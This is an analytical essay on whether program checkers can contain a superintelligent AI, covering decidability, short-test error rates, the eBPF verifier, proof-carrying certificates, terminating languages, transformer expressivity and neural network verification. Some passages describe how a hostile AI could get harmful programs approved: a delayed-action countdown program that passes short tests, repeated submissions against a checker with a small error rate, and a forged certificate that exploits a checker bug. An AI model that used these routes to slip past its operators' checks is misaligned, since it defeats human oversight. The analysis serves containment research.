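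The method works well for toy machines. Pérez-Acle enumerated all 2,744 deterministic three-state models in his format and classified each one exactly. Of these, 1,850 obeyed the safety rule and 894 broke it. But a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits, so its number of possible states is more than 20 billion digits long.

Pérez-Acle sets T = 2^m in his budget theorem, which gives a short program on which an always-correct checker must spend about 2^m steps. He concludes that "finite does not mean feasible". The theorem doesn't quite prove this for m-bit machines, because the short program has to run the checker inside itself, and the checker may not fit into m bits. It therefore applies to checkers that must judge all programs against a deadline of 2^m steps. A checker that judged only m-bit machines might be faster.

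Gumbau Mezquita's account of the difficulty is closer to what researchers know. He argues that checking one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists expect that some of these problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. He adds that if they are right, the worst cases require exponential time. That doesn't follow, because the usual assumption (that P and PSPACE differ) rules out only polynomial time, and some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

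Memory is a smaller problem for a checker than time. Melo and colleagues write that checking any finite computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need a still larger checker, and so on. Pérez-Acle proves only that an always-correct checker for programs that use m bits of memory needs at least about m bits. Otherwise, one of those programs could contain the checker and do the opposite of its verdict. About 2m bits are enough, apart from the program's text, since a simulator needs m bits for the program's current state and another m to count up to 2^m. The checker could therefore be only about twice as large as the computer it checks, but it might have to run for longer than the universe will last.

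### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and a record of who is taller than whom. Some statements are true in every finite structure. For example, if no two people in a non-empty group are the same height, someone in it is the tallest. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all such statements, and only those, in a language that can express basic logic and at least one relation between pairs of objects.

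The proof uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt. The objects in the structure it describes are moments in time and squares of tape, and the relations record M's state, its position and the contents of each square. If M halts, its run uses finitely many moments and squares, so some finite structure fits the description. If M runs forever, no finite structure fits, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that listed every statement true in all finite structures would eventually identify every machine that never halts. Simulation identifies every machine that halts, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

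Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. He objects that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He thinks a general AI needs this wider guarantee because it might modify itself into any of these configurations.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't seem to refute Melo and colleagues' claim. The theorem depends on structures of unlimited size, whereas a deployed machine is one structure of known size. Suppose the machine has m bits of memory and rewrites its own program. The new program has to fit into the same m bits, so a search through the 2^m states covers every version the machine could produce. If its owners add memory, they can check the larger machine before switching it on. If they set a maximum size in advance, there are only finitely many configurations in any fixed format, and the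 question is decidable for all of them together.

The limit on size has to hold. A machine that could copy itself onto other computers would no longer be the structure that the verifier checked, so the check would have to show that it cannot do this.

As with the halting problem, a particular statement can be provable even if no procedure works for all statements. Some safety statements have easy proofs that hold for any amount of memory. For example, a program that can only add numbers and display the result will not delete a file on a computer of any size. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their practical obstacle is the time exhaustive search takes.

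### How often short tests miss a violation

If exact checking is too slow, operators could run each program for a short time and approve it if nothing bad happens. Pérez-Acle measured how often this goes wrong. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He tested them for between 4 and 4,096 steps on a simple simulated machine with three registers (stores for a single number).

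Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and at every program length the median unsafe program first opened the safe between steps 2 and 6. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, the share missed fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

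These figures probably make the test look slightly better than it is. Pérez-Acle excluded programs that his methods could not classify as safe or unsafe, and a program with a very late violation is more likely than most to be among them. Longer programs also took longer to open the safe. The step by which 99% of the unsafe programs had done so rose from 3 at the shortest program length to 21 at the longest. A test length that works for programs of 24 instructions may therefore be far too short for programs of a million.

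A longer test does not help with every rule. Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. Some harmless programs publish the same endless sequence at a different speed for each secret, so their outputs differ in length no matter when the test stops. Even the longest tests wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the rule. Tests of 128 steps or more wrongly approved none of the programs that broke it, so their errors were on the safe side.

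The program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed every test, the longest of which covered all even numbers up to 2,000,004. As a control, Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program around the false claim that every square is below one million. That program failed the test at step 1,001, when it reached the square of 1,000.

A deadline makes it possible to check the Goldbach program. Mathematicians have verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, and the program examines about one even number per step. Anyone who knows this result can approve the program for roughly 2 × 10^18 steps without running it, even though nobody knows whether it is safe to run forever. At a billion steps per second, those steps would take more than sixty years.

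### What an error rate measures

Alfonseca and colleagues concede a small but positive error rate for approximate checking, which could mean two things. One is that the checker has only a small chance of making a mistake on any program it receives. Pérez-Acle shows that no such checker can exist when there is no time limit. If a checker that flips coins gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every program, another procedure could work through all the possible flips and take the answer with more than half the total probability. That procedure would always be right, which is impossible by the undecidability theorem.

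The error rate can therefore only be an average over some collection of programs. It may be tiny, but it depends on the collection.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast procedure can determine whether a program halts for almost all Turing machine programs, meaning that the share of n-state programs it settles approaches 100% as n grows. Their machines use a tape with a left-hand end, and computation stops if the machine moves off it.

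The proof uses the fact that, when n is large, a random program will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its early steps. The instruction for a new state is still random, so the program is equally likely to move left or right. The machine therefore follows a random walk along a line, which is certain to return to its starting point and eventually step off the end. Almost every program falls off the tape before it has repeated a state or halted, and the procedure only has to run the program for n steps to detect this.

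We can learn almost nothing about useful software from this result. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model "unsatisfactory". Their result for every kind of Turing machine is much weaker, and relies on the fact that about 13.5% of programs contain no instruction that leads to the halting state, so a checker can immediately determine that they never halt. They also compare their theorem with counting C++ programs. If we included texts with syntax errors, almost every "program" would do nothing, and the interesting ones would all be in a vanishingly small minority.

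According to *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012), Calude and Stay found in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) that the times at which a program of a given length can stop become rapidly sparser as the times get longer. It is therefore reasonable to bet that a program that has already run for a very long time will never stop. Calude and Dumitrescu later published two "anytime" algorithms for the halting problem (cited in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, 2021). An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever the user interrupts it, and its answers generally improve with more time.

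Pérez-Acle's random programs show a similar pattern, with nearly all the violations coming early. To apply this to containment, we need to know whether the programs a superintelligence submits would resemble random ones.

### Random programs and hostile ones

In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but everyone is confident it won't. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, particularly one that changes its behaviour as it learns.

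Their doubt seems justified when the check is a short test. To get a harmful program approved, a superintelligence could write something less elaborate than d, such as the program Pérez-Acle describes, which counts down from a number and then opens the safe. If it starts from one million, it opens the safe at step 2,000,003, so it passes every test of two million steps or fewer. The program's author needs only a rough idea of how long the test lasts, not a copy of the checker.

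A low error rate is much less reassuring when the machine can make repeated attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. After a thousand harmful submissions, the chance that it has approved at least one is about 63%. This can happen even if the machine isn't malicious. If it searches for programs that do well at some task and pass the check, the search may favour harmful programs that the checker fails to detect.

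An error rate measured on random programs shouldn't reassure anyone about programs that a superintelligence wrote. Operators could keep the checker secret or vary the length of the test, but then they would be relying on the superintelligence not guessing what they had done.

A sound checker avoids this problem, since a hostile author can make it refuse a program but cannot get a harmful one approved unless the checker has a bug. When Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small version of his language, his sound methods decided whether 98.2% of them were safe and were never wrong. Programs that short are easy to analyse, so we can't expect the same percentage for useful software. But a superintelligence that wanted its programs approved could write them in a form that is easy to check.

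## Can a machine be allowed to run only programs that can be checked?

Engineers have built several systems that accept only programs in a form they can check. Each rejects some harmless programs, and how much this matters depends on which ones it rejects and whether anyone can rewrite them to pass.

### What a checkable set has to contain

Pérez-Acle writes his weaker alternative to completeness as O ⊆ A ⊆ P. P is the set of all programs that keep the rule, O is the set of programs that the operator must be able to run, and A is the set that the gatekeeper admits. A has to include everything in O and nothing outside P. He calls a set that does this a separator, and his Theorem 4 gives the conditions for having a usable one:

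- A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet the requirement exactly when some decidable set fits between O and P.
- A gatekeeper that may keep a program waiting forever can meet it exactly when some confirmable set fits between them. A set is confirmable if a procedure eventually approves every member and never approves anything else.

The proof is short, because a gatekeeper that meets the requirement defines such a set, and a procedure that decides which programs belong to such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. The theorem doesn't help anyone find the set, but it shows that whether one exists depends on the choice of O. If the operator insists on running every safe program, O equals P, so A must also equal P, and the problem is undecidable again.

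Making some safe programs optional doesn't by itself make the problem easier. Suppose every program carries a tag of 0 or 1, and the operator must run only the safe programs tagged 1. The infinitely many safe programs tagged 0 are then optional, but the problem is as hard as before because any program can carry either tag. It helps if the required programs have a recognisable form. In Pérez-Acle's simplest example, O contains only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can easily recognise these programs, but they are useless.

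He also measured how many safe programs a crude check rejects, using the small finite models that he had classified exactly. The check admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the confidentiality rule, a check that admits only models that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the safe three-state models and 10.9% of the safe five-state models. The shares probably fell because a larger model has more places where an operation can appear without the run ever reaching it.

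A checker that follows each model from its starting state can classify all of them correctly, including the safe ones that the crude check refuses, so undecidability did not cause these losses. The best-known verifier in everyday use also works by following a program's paths.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

The kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls the hardware and every other program. Companies use a system called eBPF to add small programs to the kernel for tasks such as routing network traffic and scheduling work on processors. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a verifier must establish that the program stays within its permitted memory, releases any locks it takes, and eventually stops. If the verifier can't establish this, the kernel rejects the program.

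Strict limits make the verifier's job manageable. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists several:

- The verifier examines at most a million instructions, and an instruction counts again each time the verifier examines it on another path.
- A program from a user without special privileges can have at most 4,096 instructions.
- Each program has 512 bytes of stack, the working memory for its local variables.
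- A program can call only the kernel functions that developers have made available to programs of its type.

According to the reference site eBPF Docs, the verifier refused every program that contained a loop until Linux 5.3, so programmers had to write out each repetition. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow every round to the end, but each round counts towards the million-instruction limit. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) points out that even modest nested loops can hit this limit. A loop of a thousand rounds inside another loop of a thousand rounds would reach it. Programmers can instead use a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times. This function guarantees that the loop ends, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each round (eBPF Docs).

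As the verifier follows a path, it keeps a summary of what each register might contain. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the summary records whether the value is a number or a memory address, its smallest and largest possible values, and any bits that are known. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier sets the minimum to 9 on the path where the test is true and the maximum to 8 on the other. It skips the rest of a path when it has already approved a summary that covers the current one.

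These summaries do not record how two values depend on each other. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a safe program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte store. If the first record takes up u bytes, the second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past byte 800. The verifier records only that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

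Refusals like this create a good deal of work for programmers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made because the verifier refused a safe program. In 27 cases, the programmers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 they got the compiler to produce different instructions, and in 15 they rewrote code so that the verifier could analyze it. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier. One cache should have needed two programs, but its developers had to divide it into seven and limit the size of the data it handled.

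The eBPF verifier can reject a correct program, even one with only two short functions. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example that the verifier rejects when the programmer turns off the compiler's optimisations.

We can't tell from any of this what fraction of safe programs the verifier refuses, and the histories leave out programmers who gave up. But they suggest that a refusal usually means extra work, since in most of these cases the programmers found another way to write the same program.

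The verifier can also improve without becoming less strict. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a change that lets the verifier recognise some branches that can never run. The modified verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard one refuses, and the two gave the same verdicts on 5,563 other test configurations.

Wrong approvals are a more serious problem for containment. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul took control of an Ubuntu machine by exploiting an error in how the verifier tracked the range of 32-bit values. In 2023, Google researchers found another serious flaw in the rule for skipping paths, which made the verifier treat some unsafe paths as already approved.

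Kernel developers now use a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's range calculations are correct, and Cai and colleagues report that it runs as part of the verifier's routine testing. However, Jia and colleagues write that eBPF and similar systems "no longer pursue unprivileged use cases". eBPF's safety checks are meant to catch programming mistakes, and only trusted administrators are supposed to load programs. A superintelligence would be a far more dangerous author than the ordinary users eBPF's developers no longer try to support. eBPF therefore shows that a restricted class of programs can be useful, but it is poor evidence that a verifier can stop harmful programs written by a hostile author.

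### Programs that come with proofs

If a program's author supplies a proof, the gatekeeper can accept more safe programs without doing much more analysis itself. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea, proof-carrying code, in 1996, using programs that filter network traffic as an example.

An early attempt to use it for eBPF, called ExoBPF, ended after the proofs turned out to be very large. Two newer projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, ask for a proof only where the ordinary verifier gets stuck:

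1. The verifier reaches an operation that it can't show to be safe. It writes a formula that is true only if the program can reach that operation and break the safety condition there.
2. A program outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true.
3. A checker inside the kernel goes through the proof one step at a time. If every step is valid, the verifier continues.

The proof for the program that writes two records has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It simplifies u + (800 − u) to 800, so the formula requires 800 to be greater than 800, which is impossible. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it previously refused. The kernel can check 98.6% of the certificates in about 13 millionths of a second each.

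The checker has to be trustworthy, even if the person or machine that writes the proof isn't. BCF's checker contains about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. In some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof's author supplied. Another bug involved a rule that replaces y × a < x × a with the statement that y is less than x if a is positive, and greater than x if a is negative.

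This is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But 8-bit numbers run only from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. If y is 64, x is 0 and a is 2, then y × a is less than x × a even though y is greater than x. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted for every formula. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

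They then wrote a replacement, also called Keel, and proved in the proof language Lean that it accepts a certificate only when the formula can never be true. Keel rejects the forgeries, accepts 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker rejects, and checks certificates in the kernel 1.3 times as fast. They also proved that Keel's time and memory use grow no faster than the size of its input, so an author can't stall the kernel with a huge certificate.

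Keel's users still have to trust the eBPF verifier that writes the formulas, the C compiler, and the assumptions about how C and the kernel behave. A superintelligence that couldn't find a mistake in Keel might still find one in these. But Keel removes a component that an attacker could have exploited, and the errors Cai and colleagues found suggest that a checker for a superintelligence's programs would itself need to be proved correct.

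### The safe programs that every rulebook omits

With certificates, a gatekeeper refuses fewer safe programs, but it still refuses some. For every sound n-bit rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program q, about n bits long, that no certificate can get accepted. The program tries every possible certificate in turn and opens the safe only if one of them certifies q itself. A sound rulebook can't accept such a certificate, because q would then open the safe.

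Pérez-Acle built q for four sound checkers in what he calls Simulation 5:

- One approved programs whose text did not contain the forbidden operation.
- One required in addition that the program contain no loops.
- One approved programs that stopped within 1,000 steps without performing the operation.
- One allowed the operation only in code that could never run.

These checkers were between 64 and 409 characters long, and each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker approved its own q, and no q opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

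Adding q to the rulebook by hand would still leave it incomplete, because every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If one omitted only finitely many, adding them all would produce a sound and complete rulebook, which is impossible.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) makes a different argument. Hasan measures a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. He encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. He then proves that a given sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n" once n is large enough.

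To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for some enormous n. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of a statement of this kind for that n, then print the x in the statement. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log n bits. It would be much shorter than n bits, contradicting the claim that no program that short can produce x.

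The theorem is correct, but Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity doesn't follow from it. The difficulty lies in proving that x is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible beyond some threshold, but a verifier doesn't have to prove that. If the policy is that the output must start with a zero, half of all possible outputs comply, including extremely complex ones, and a checker can confirm each of them by reading its first digit.

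Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead. But he defines certification as the existence of a proof that the system can check, so if his conclusion were right, it would apply to the attached proofs too.

### Languages in which every program stops

The eBPF verifier follows most loops step by step to show that they end. A language can instead guarantee that every program stops. One way is to allow only loops whose number of rounds is set before they begin. Coq, the proof checker used to settle the five-state busy beaver, is more flexible. It lets a function call itself if each call works on something smaller, such as a shorter list.

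HaltHarm, the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' impossibility proof, can't be written in a language whose programs always halt, because it has to run an arbitrary Turing machine for as long as that machine keeps going. Using such a language removes the obstacle in that proof, but programs can still cause harm before they halt. Some questions about what these programs output also remain undecidable, as Pérez-Acle showed with programs that simulate a Turing machine for n steps.

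A language in which every program stops also can't contain its own interpreter, meaning a program that can run any program in the language, provided that the language can do simple operations such as adding one. Suppose it did contain one. We could then write a program d that takes another program's text, runs that program on its own text, and adds one to the result. Because every program in the language stops, d would return a number when given its own text, and that number would have to be one greater than itself.

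In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that even the functions a terminating language can express may require vastly longer programs. Choose any computable rate of growth, such as 2^n. Blum's size theorem says that some function has an n-bit program in a general language but no program of 2^n bits or fewer in the terminating one. The same is true if we replace 2^n with a tower of n twos, or any other computable function. We can construct an example as follows:

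1. Choose a very large number N, and list all the programs in the terminating language that are at most N bits long. There are finitely many of them, say m.
2. Define a function g. For each i from 1 to m, g(i) is one more than the result of the i-th program on input i. For all other inputs, g is 0.
3. Every program on the list gives a different answer from g on at least one input. In the terminating language, a program for g must therefore be longer than N bits. At least one exists, because a program can store the m values in a table.
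4. In a general language, a program for g needs only an interpreter for the terminating language, a few instructions, and a description of N.

Suppose the interpreter and instructions take 100,000 bits. We can choose N = 2^200,000, which takes very little space to write down. The general program is then only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, while the shortest terminating program for g is longer than 2^200,000 bits, so it wouldn't fit in any computer anyone could build.

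Ordinary algorithms avoid this large increase in program length because programmers can usually find some upper limit on the running time. If a program finishes within 2^n steps on inputs of length n, they can rewrite it as a loop with 2^n rounds. Each round simulates one step of the original program, or does nothing if the original has finished. The new program consists of the old one, a simulator and a formula for the limit, so it isn't much longer. It can also leave the loop once the answer is ready.

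The same method works for far larger limits, including a tower of n twos. An algorithm that needed more time than that would be useless on all but the tiniest inputs. Blum's gap can occur only when no short formula in the terminating language gives a limit on the general program's running time.

Servers and operating systems can use terminating programs even though they are supposed to run indefinitely. A terminating program can handle one request, and a simple loop outside it can call it again for the next. eBPF programs work in much this way, since the kernel runs them whenever a particular event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet.

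Programmers have to do extra work in a language that guarantees every program stops. For example, a program might take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this program stops for every starting number, but nobody has proved it. The language will therefore reject the obvious version of the program, but it will accept a version limited to a billion steps.

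An explicit limit can also be far too high. A loop of 10^100 rounds satisfies the rule that every program must stop, but it would hang the machine just as an infinite loop would. Operators would also need a time limit, and with one they may not need the language to guarantee that programs stop. Rex, which Jia and colleagues built as an alternative to eBPF, has no separate verifier. It accepts kernel extensions written in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors, and uses a timer to stop any extension that runs too long. Programmers find this less restrictive, but they have to trust the Rust compiler and Rex's own supporting code.

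### When the proof is what is missing

Operators who restrict a machine to a checkable class of programs can lose a useful program because the language can't express it, or because nobody has found a proof of its safety that the gatekeeper accepts. Terminating languages rarely prevent people from expressing the algorithms they use, so in practice most of the losses come from missing proofs. Better tools can reduce these losses.

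AI systems have begun to reduce the human work needed to write programs and prove them correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Bursuc and colleagues reported that models generally available at the time had success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The rates probably differ partly because Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically, whereas Lean leaves more of them to the author. The best result on the easier task of getting Dafny to verify an existing program rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

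The benchmark consists mostly of short, self-contained functions, so these percentages don't measure how well AI systems would do on an operating system or a large scientific program. The percentages also date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

Keel gives some idea of what is possible with larger proofs. The proof that its C code meets the specification is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of its time and memory limits is another 12,863. Cai and colleagues designed the checker and worked out which theorems and lemmas they needed, and used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs. Lean checked all of them, so an error by an AI system could waste the researchers' time but could not produce a false theorem, unless Lean itself had a bug. One successful project by specialists doesn't show how often such attempts fail, but a small university team might well not have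 attempted proofs this long without AI.

Some programs will still be refused even if people get better at writing proofs. The Goldbach program will remain unapproved until someone proves the conjecture, and no sound rulebook can ever certify its own q.

A superintelligence, though, may have less trouble than human programmers in supplying proofs for its own programs. A machine that knows why its program is safe could write the reason down as a formal proof, and a more capable machine should be able to do this more often. A checker that remained sound might therefore refuse fewer programs as the machine became more capable. This assumes that the machine can explain the programs it writes. If it produces them by trial and error or by training, it may not understand why they work any better than its operators do.

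## Do neural networks and AI agents stay within a checkable class?

Developers build today's most capable AI systems around neural networks, which they train on data instead of writing line by line. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be Turing-complete because its programmers would use a Turing-complete language. The argument is weak, because a calculator written in such a language still only does arithmetic. Whether an AI system stays within a checkable class depends on what the finished system can compute, which in turn depends on how its builders connect the network to memory and to other programs.

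### A single pass through a network

A neural network is in effect a long arithmetic formula. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. Most large language models use a type of network called a transformer. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The layers then combine information from different positions in the text, and the last layer scores every token that could come next.

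A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so for any input, a single pass stops after a number of steps that anyone can calculate beforehand. A single pass therefore can't run HaltHarm, the program in the impossibility proof.

Researchers know fairly exactly what a transformer can do in a single pass, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. In a single pass, a transformer that reads n tokens and stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of gates, each computing AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe transformers that answer immediately as "far from Turing-complete". If standard conjectures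 in complexity theory hold, such a transformer can't always tell whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets.

These limits concern one fixed transformer and ever longer inputs. A large enough transformer might still handle every map up to a certain size.

### What a loop and a memory add

A chatbot runs its network many times. After each pass, the software adds a token to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The network can use the tokens it has already produced as working memory. Researchers call intermediate tokens used this way a chain of thought.

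Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by producing t intermediate tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer doesn't store the tape. It works out which symbol the machine is reading by adding up all the past moves to get the machine's position, then looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

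The power of the whole system therefore depends on how many intermediate tokens the software allows, as these results from Kolaitis and Sengupta and Merrill and Sabharwal show:

| Intermediate tokens allowed for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
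| Up to some fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Most of these proofs use an idealised transformer with parameters chosen by mathematicians, so a trained network might not have the same abilities. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) avoided this problem in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by testing a real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote a prompt containing 2,027 rules that together imitate a small universal Turing machine. Their software kept a string of symbols. At each step, it showed Gemini the prompt and two neighbouring symbols, added Gemini's answer to the end of the string, and moved one place along. They used settings that made Gemini always give the same answer to the same input, and checked that it applied every rule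 correctly.

The resulting computer is universal but extremely slow. When the string is 100 symbols long, imitating a single move to the right takes nearly a million calls to Gemini. Gemini only has to find a pair of symbols in a list, which an ordinary lookup table could also do. The system is universal because of the loop and a string that can grow without limit. So universality is easy to get, and we can infer almost nothing from it about whether a system is intelligent or dangerous.

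This universality is also easy to remove. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols to the string, while the others add one for each place the software moves along. Without those 16 rules, the unread part of the string would never get longer, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system isn't universal. Ordinary chatbots have similar limits. The software usually stops after a maximum number of tokens, and the network can read only a limited stretch of text. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

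Suppose a network takes only the latest 256,000 tokens as input, its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the software always picks the one with the highest score. There are about 10^1,280,000 possible texts of that length, so the network's output must eventually repeat, like that of any computer with finite memory and no new input. Whether it ever produces a forbidden token is therefore decidable, though nobody could find the answer by going through all the possible texts.

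### Agents that run code

An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to save files, search the web or run programs. Either of two common tools can make the whole system universal again. One is a memory outside the network. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a language model with an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, with the help of simple software that handles the reading and writing. The other is a way to run code, because an agent that can write and run a Python program can start any computation, however limited its network is.

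Alfonseca and colleagues are right that agents like these are Turing-complete, apart from the finite memory of real computers. But builders choose whether to let an agent run code, and CSER's reply that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines applies to agents that aren't allowed to. Builders who want their agent to run code could limit each program's time and memory, accept only programs in a restricted language such as eBPF's, or run the code where it has no effect on anything else.

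How much capability an AI system loses depends on which of these restrictions its builders choose. Limiting it to single passes would remove most step-by-step reasoning. A generous limit on the number of steps would remove almost no useful capability, because the computations it ruled out would be too long to run anyway. A polynomial number of intermediate tokens is enough to solve every problem in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even this many passes through a large transformer would probably take too much computation in practice.

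The claim that a superintelligent machine must be Turing-complete therefore seems wrong if it means the machine needs unlimited computation. However, a system that always stops can still be too complicated to check, and this is the main difficulty with neural networks.

### How to verify a neural network

Nobody can try every input to a network that reads even a page of text. A verifier instead expresses the network and the property as a set of constraints, then searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

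Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

- The input x lies between 0 and 2.
- The hidden unit computes h = max(0, x − 1). Engineers call this function a ReLU.
- The output is y = 2h + 1.

Suppose the rule is that y must never exceed 3. The verifier adds the opposite, y > 3, to the constraints and looks for a solution. The ReLU gives two cases:

1. If x is at most 1, then h = 0 and y = 1, so y is not greater than 3.
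2. If x is at least 1, then h = x − 1 and y = 2x − 1. Since x is at most 2, y is at most 3.

Neither case has a solution, so the rule holds for all infinitely many values of x. If the rule were that y must never exceed 2, the second case would have solutions. One of them is x = 1.8, which gives y = 2.6, and the verifier would report it as a counterexample.

Each hidden unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. In the example, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between 1 and 3. These bounds prove the original rule, so the verifier does not need to consider the two cases separately.

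Simple ranges can be too loose, for the same reason that the eBPF verifier rejects the program that writes two records. Suppose the output were x − h instead. Its true maximum is 1, but the ranges alone, 0 to 2 for x and 0 to 1 for h, only show that it is at most 2. A better method tracks how h depends on x. Because h is never less than x − 1, x − h is never more than x − (x − 1), which is 1. The best current tools calculate bounds of this kind through the whole network and divide the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle it.

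In 2017, Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, one of the first verifiers to handle networks built for a practical task. They applied it to 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Among other things, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also proved that the general problem of verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponential time.

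### The size of the networks that tools can check

Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed in 2025 on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 30 sets, which contained 3,618 problems about 553 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The ACAS Xu networks are still among them. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks:

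| Problem set | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SafeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generate camera images | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
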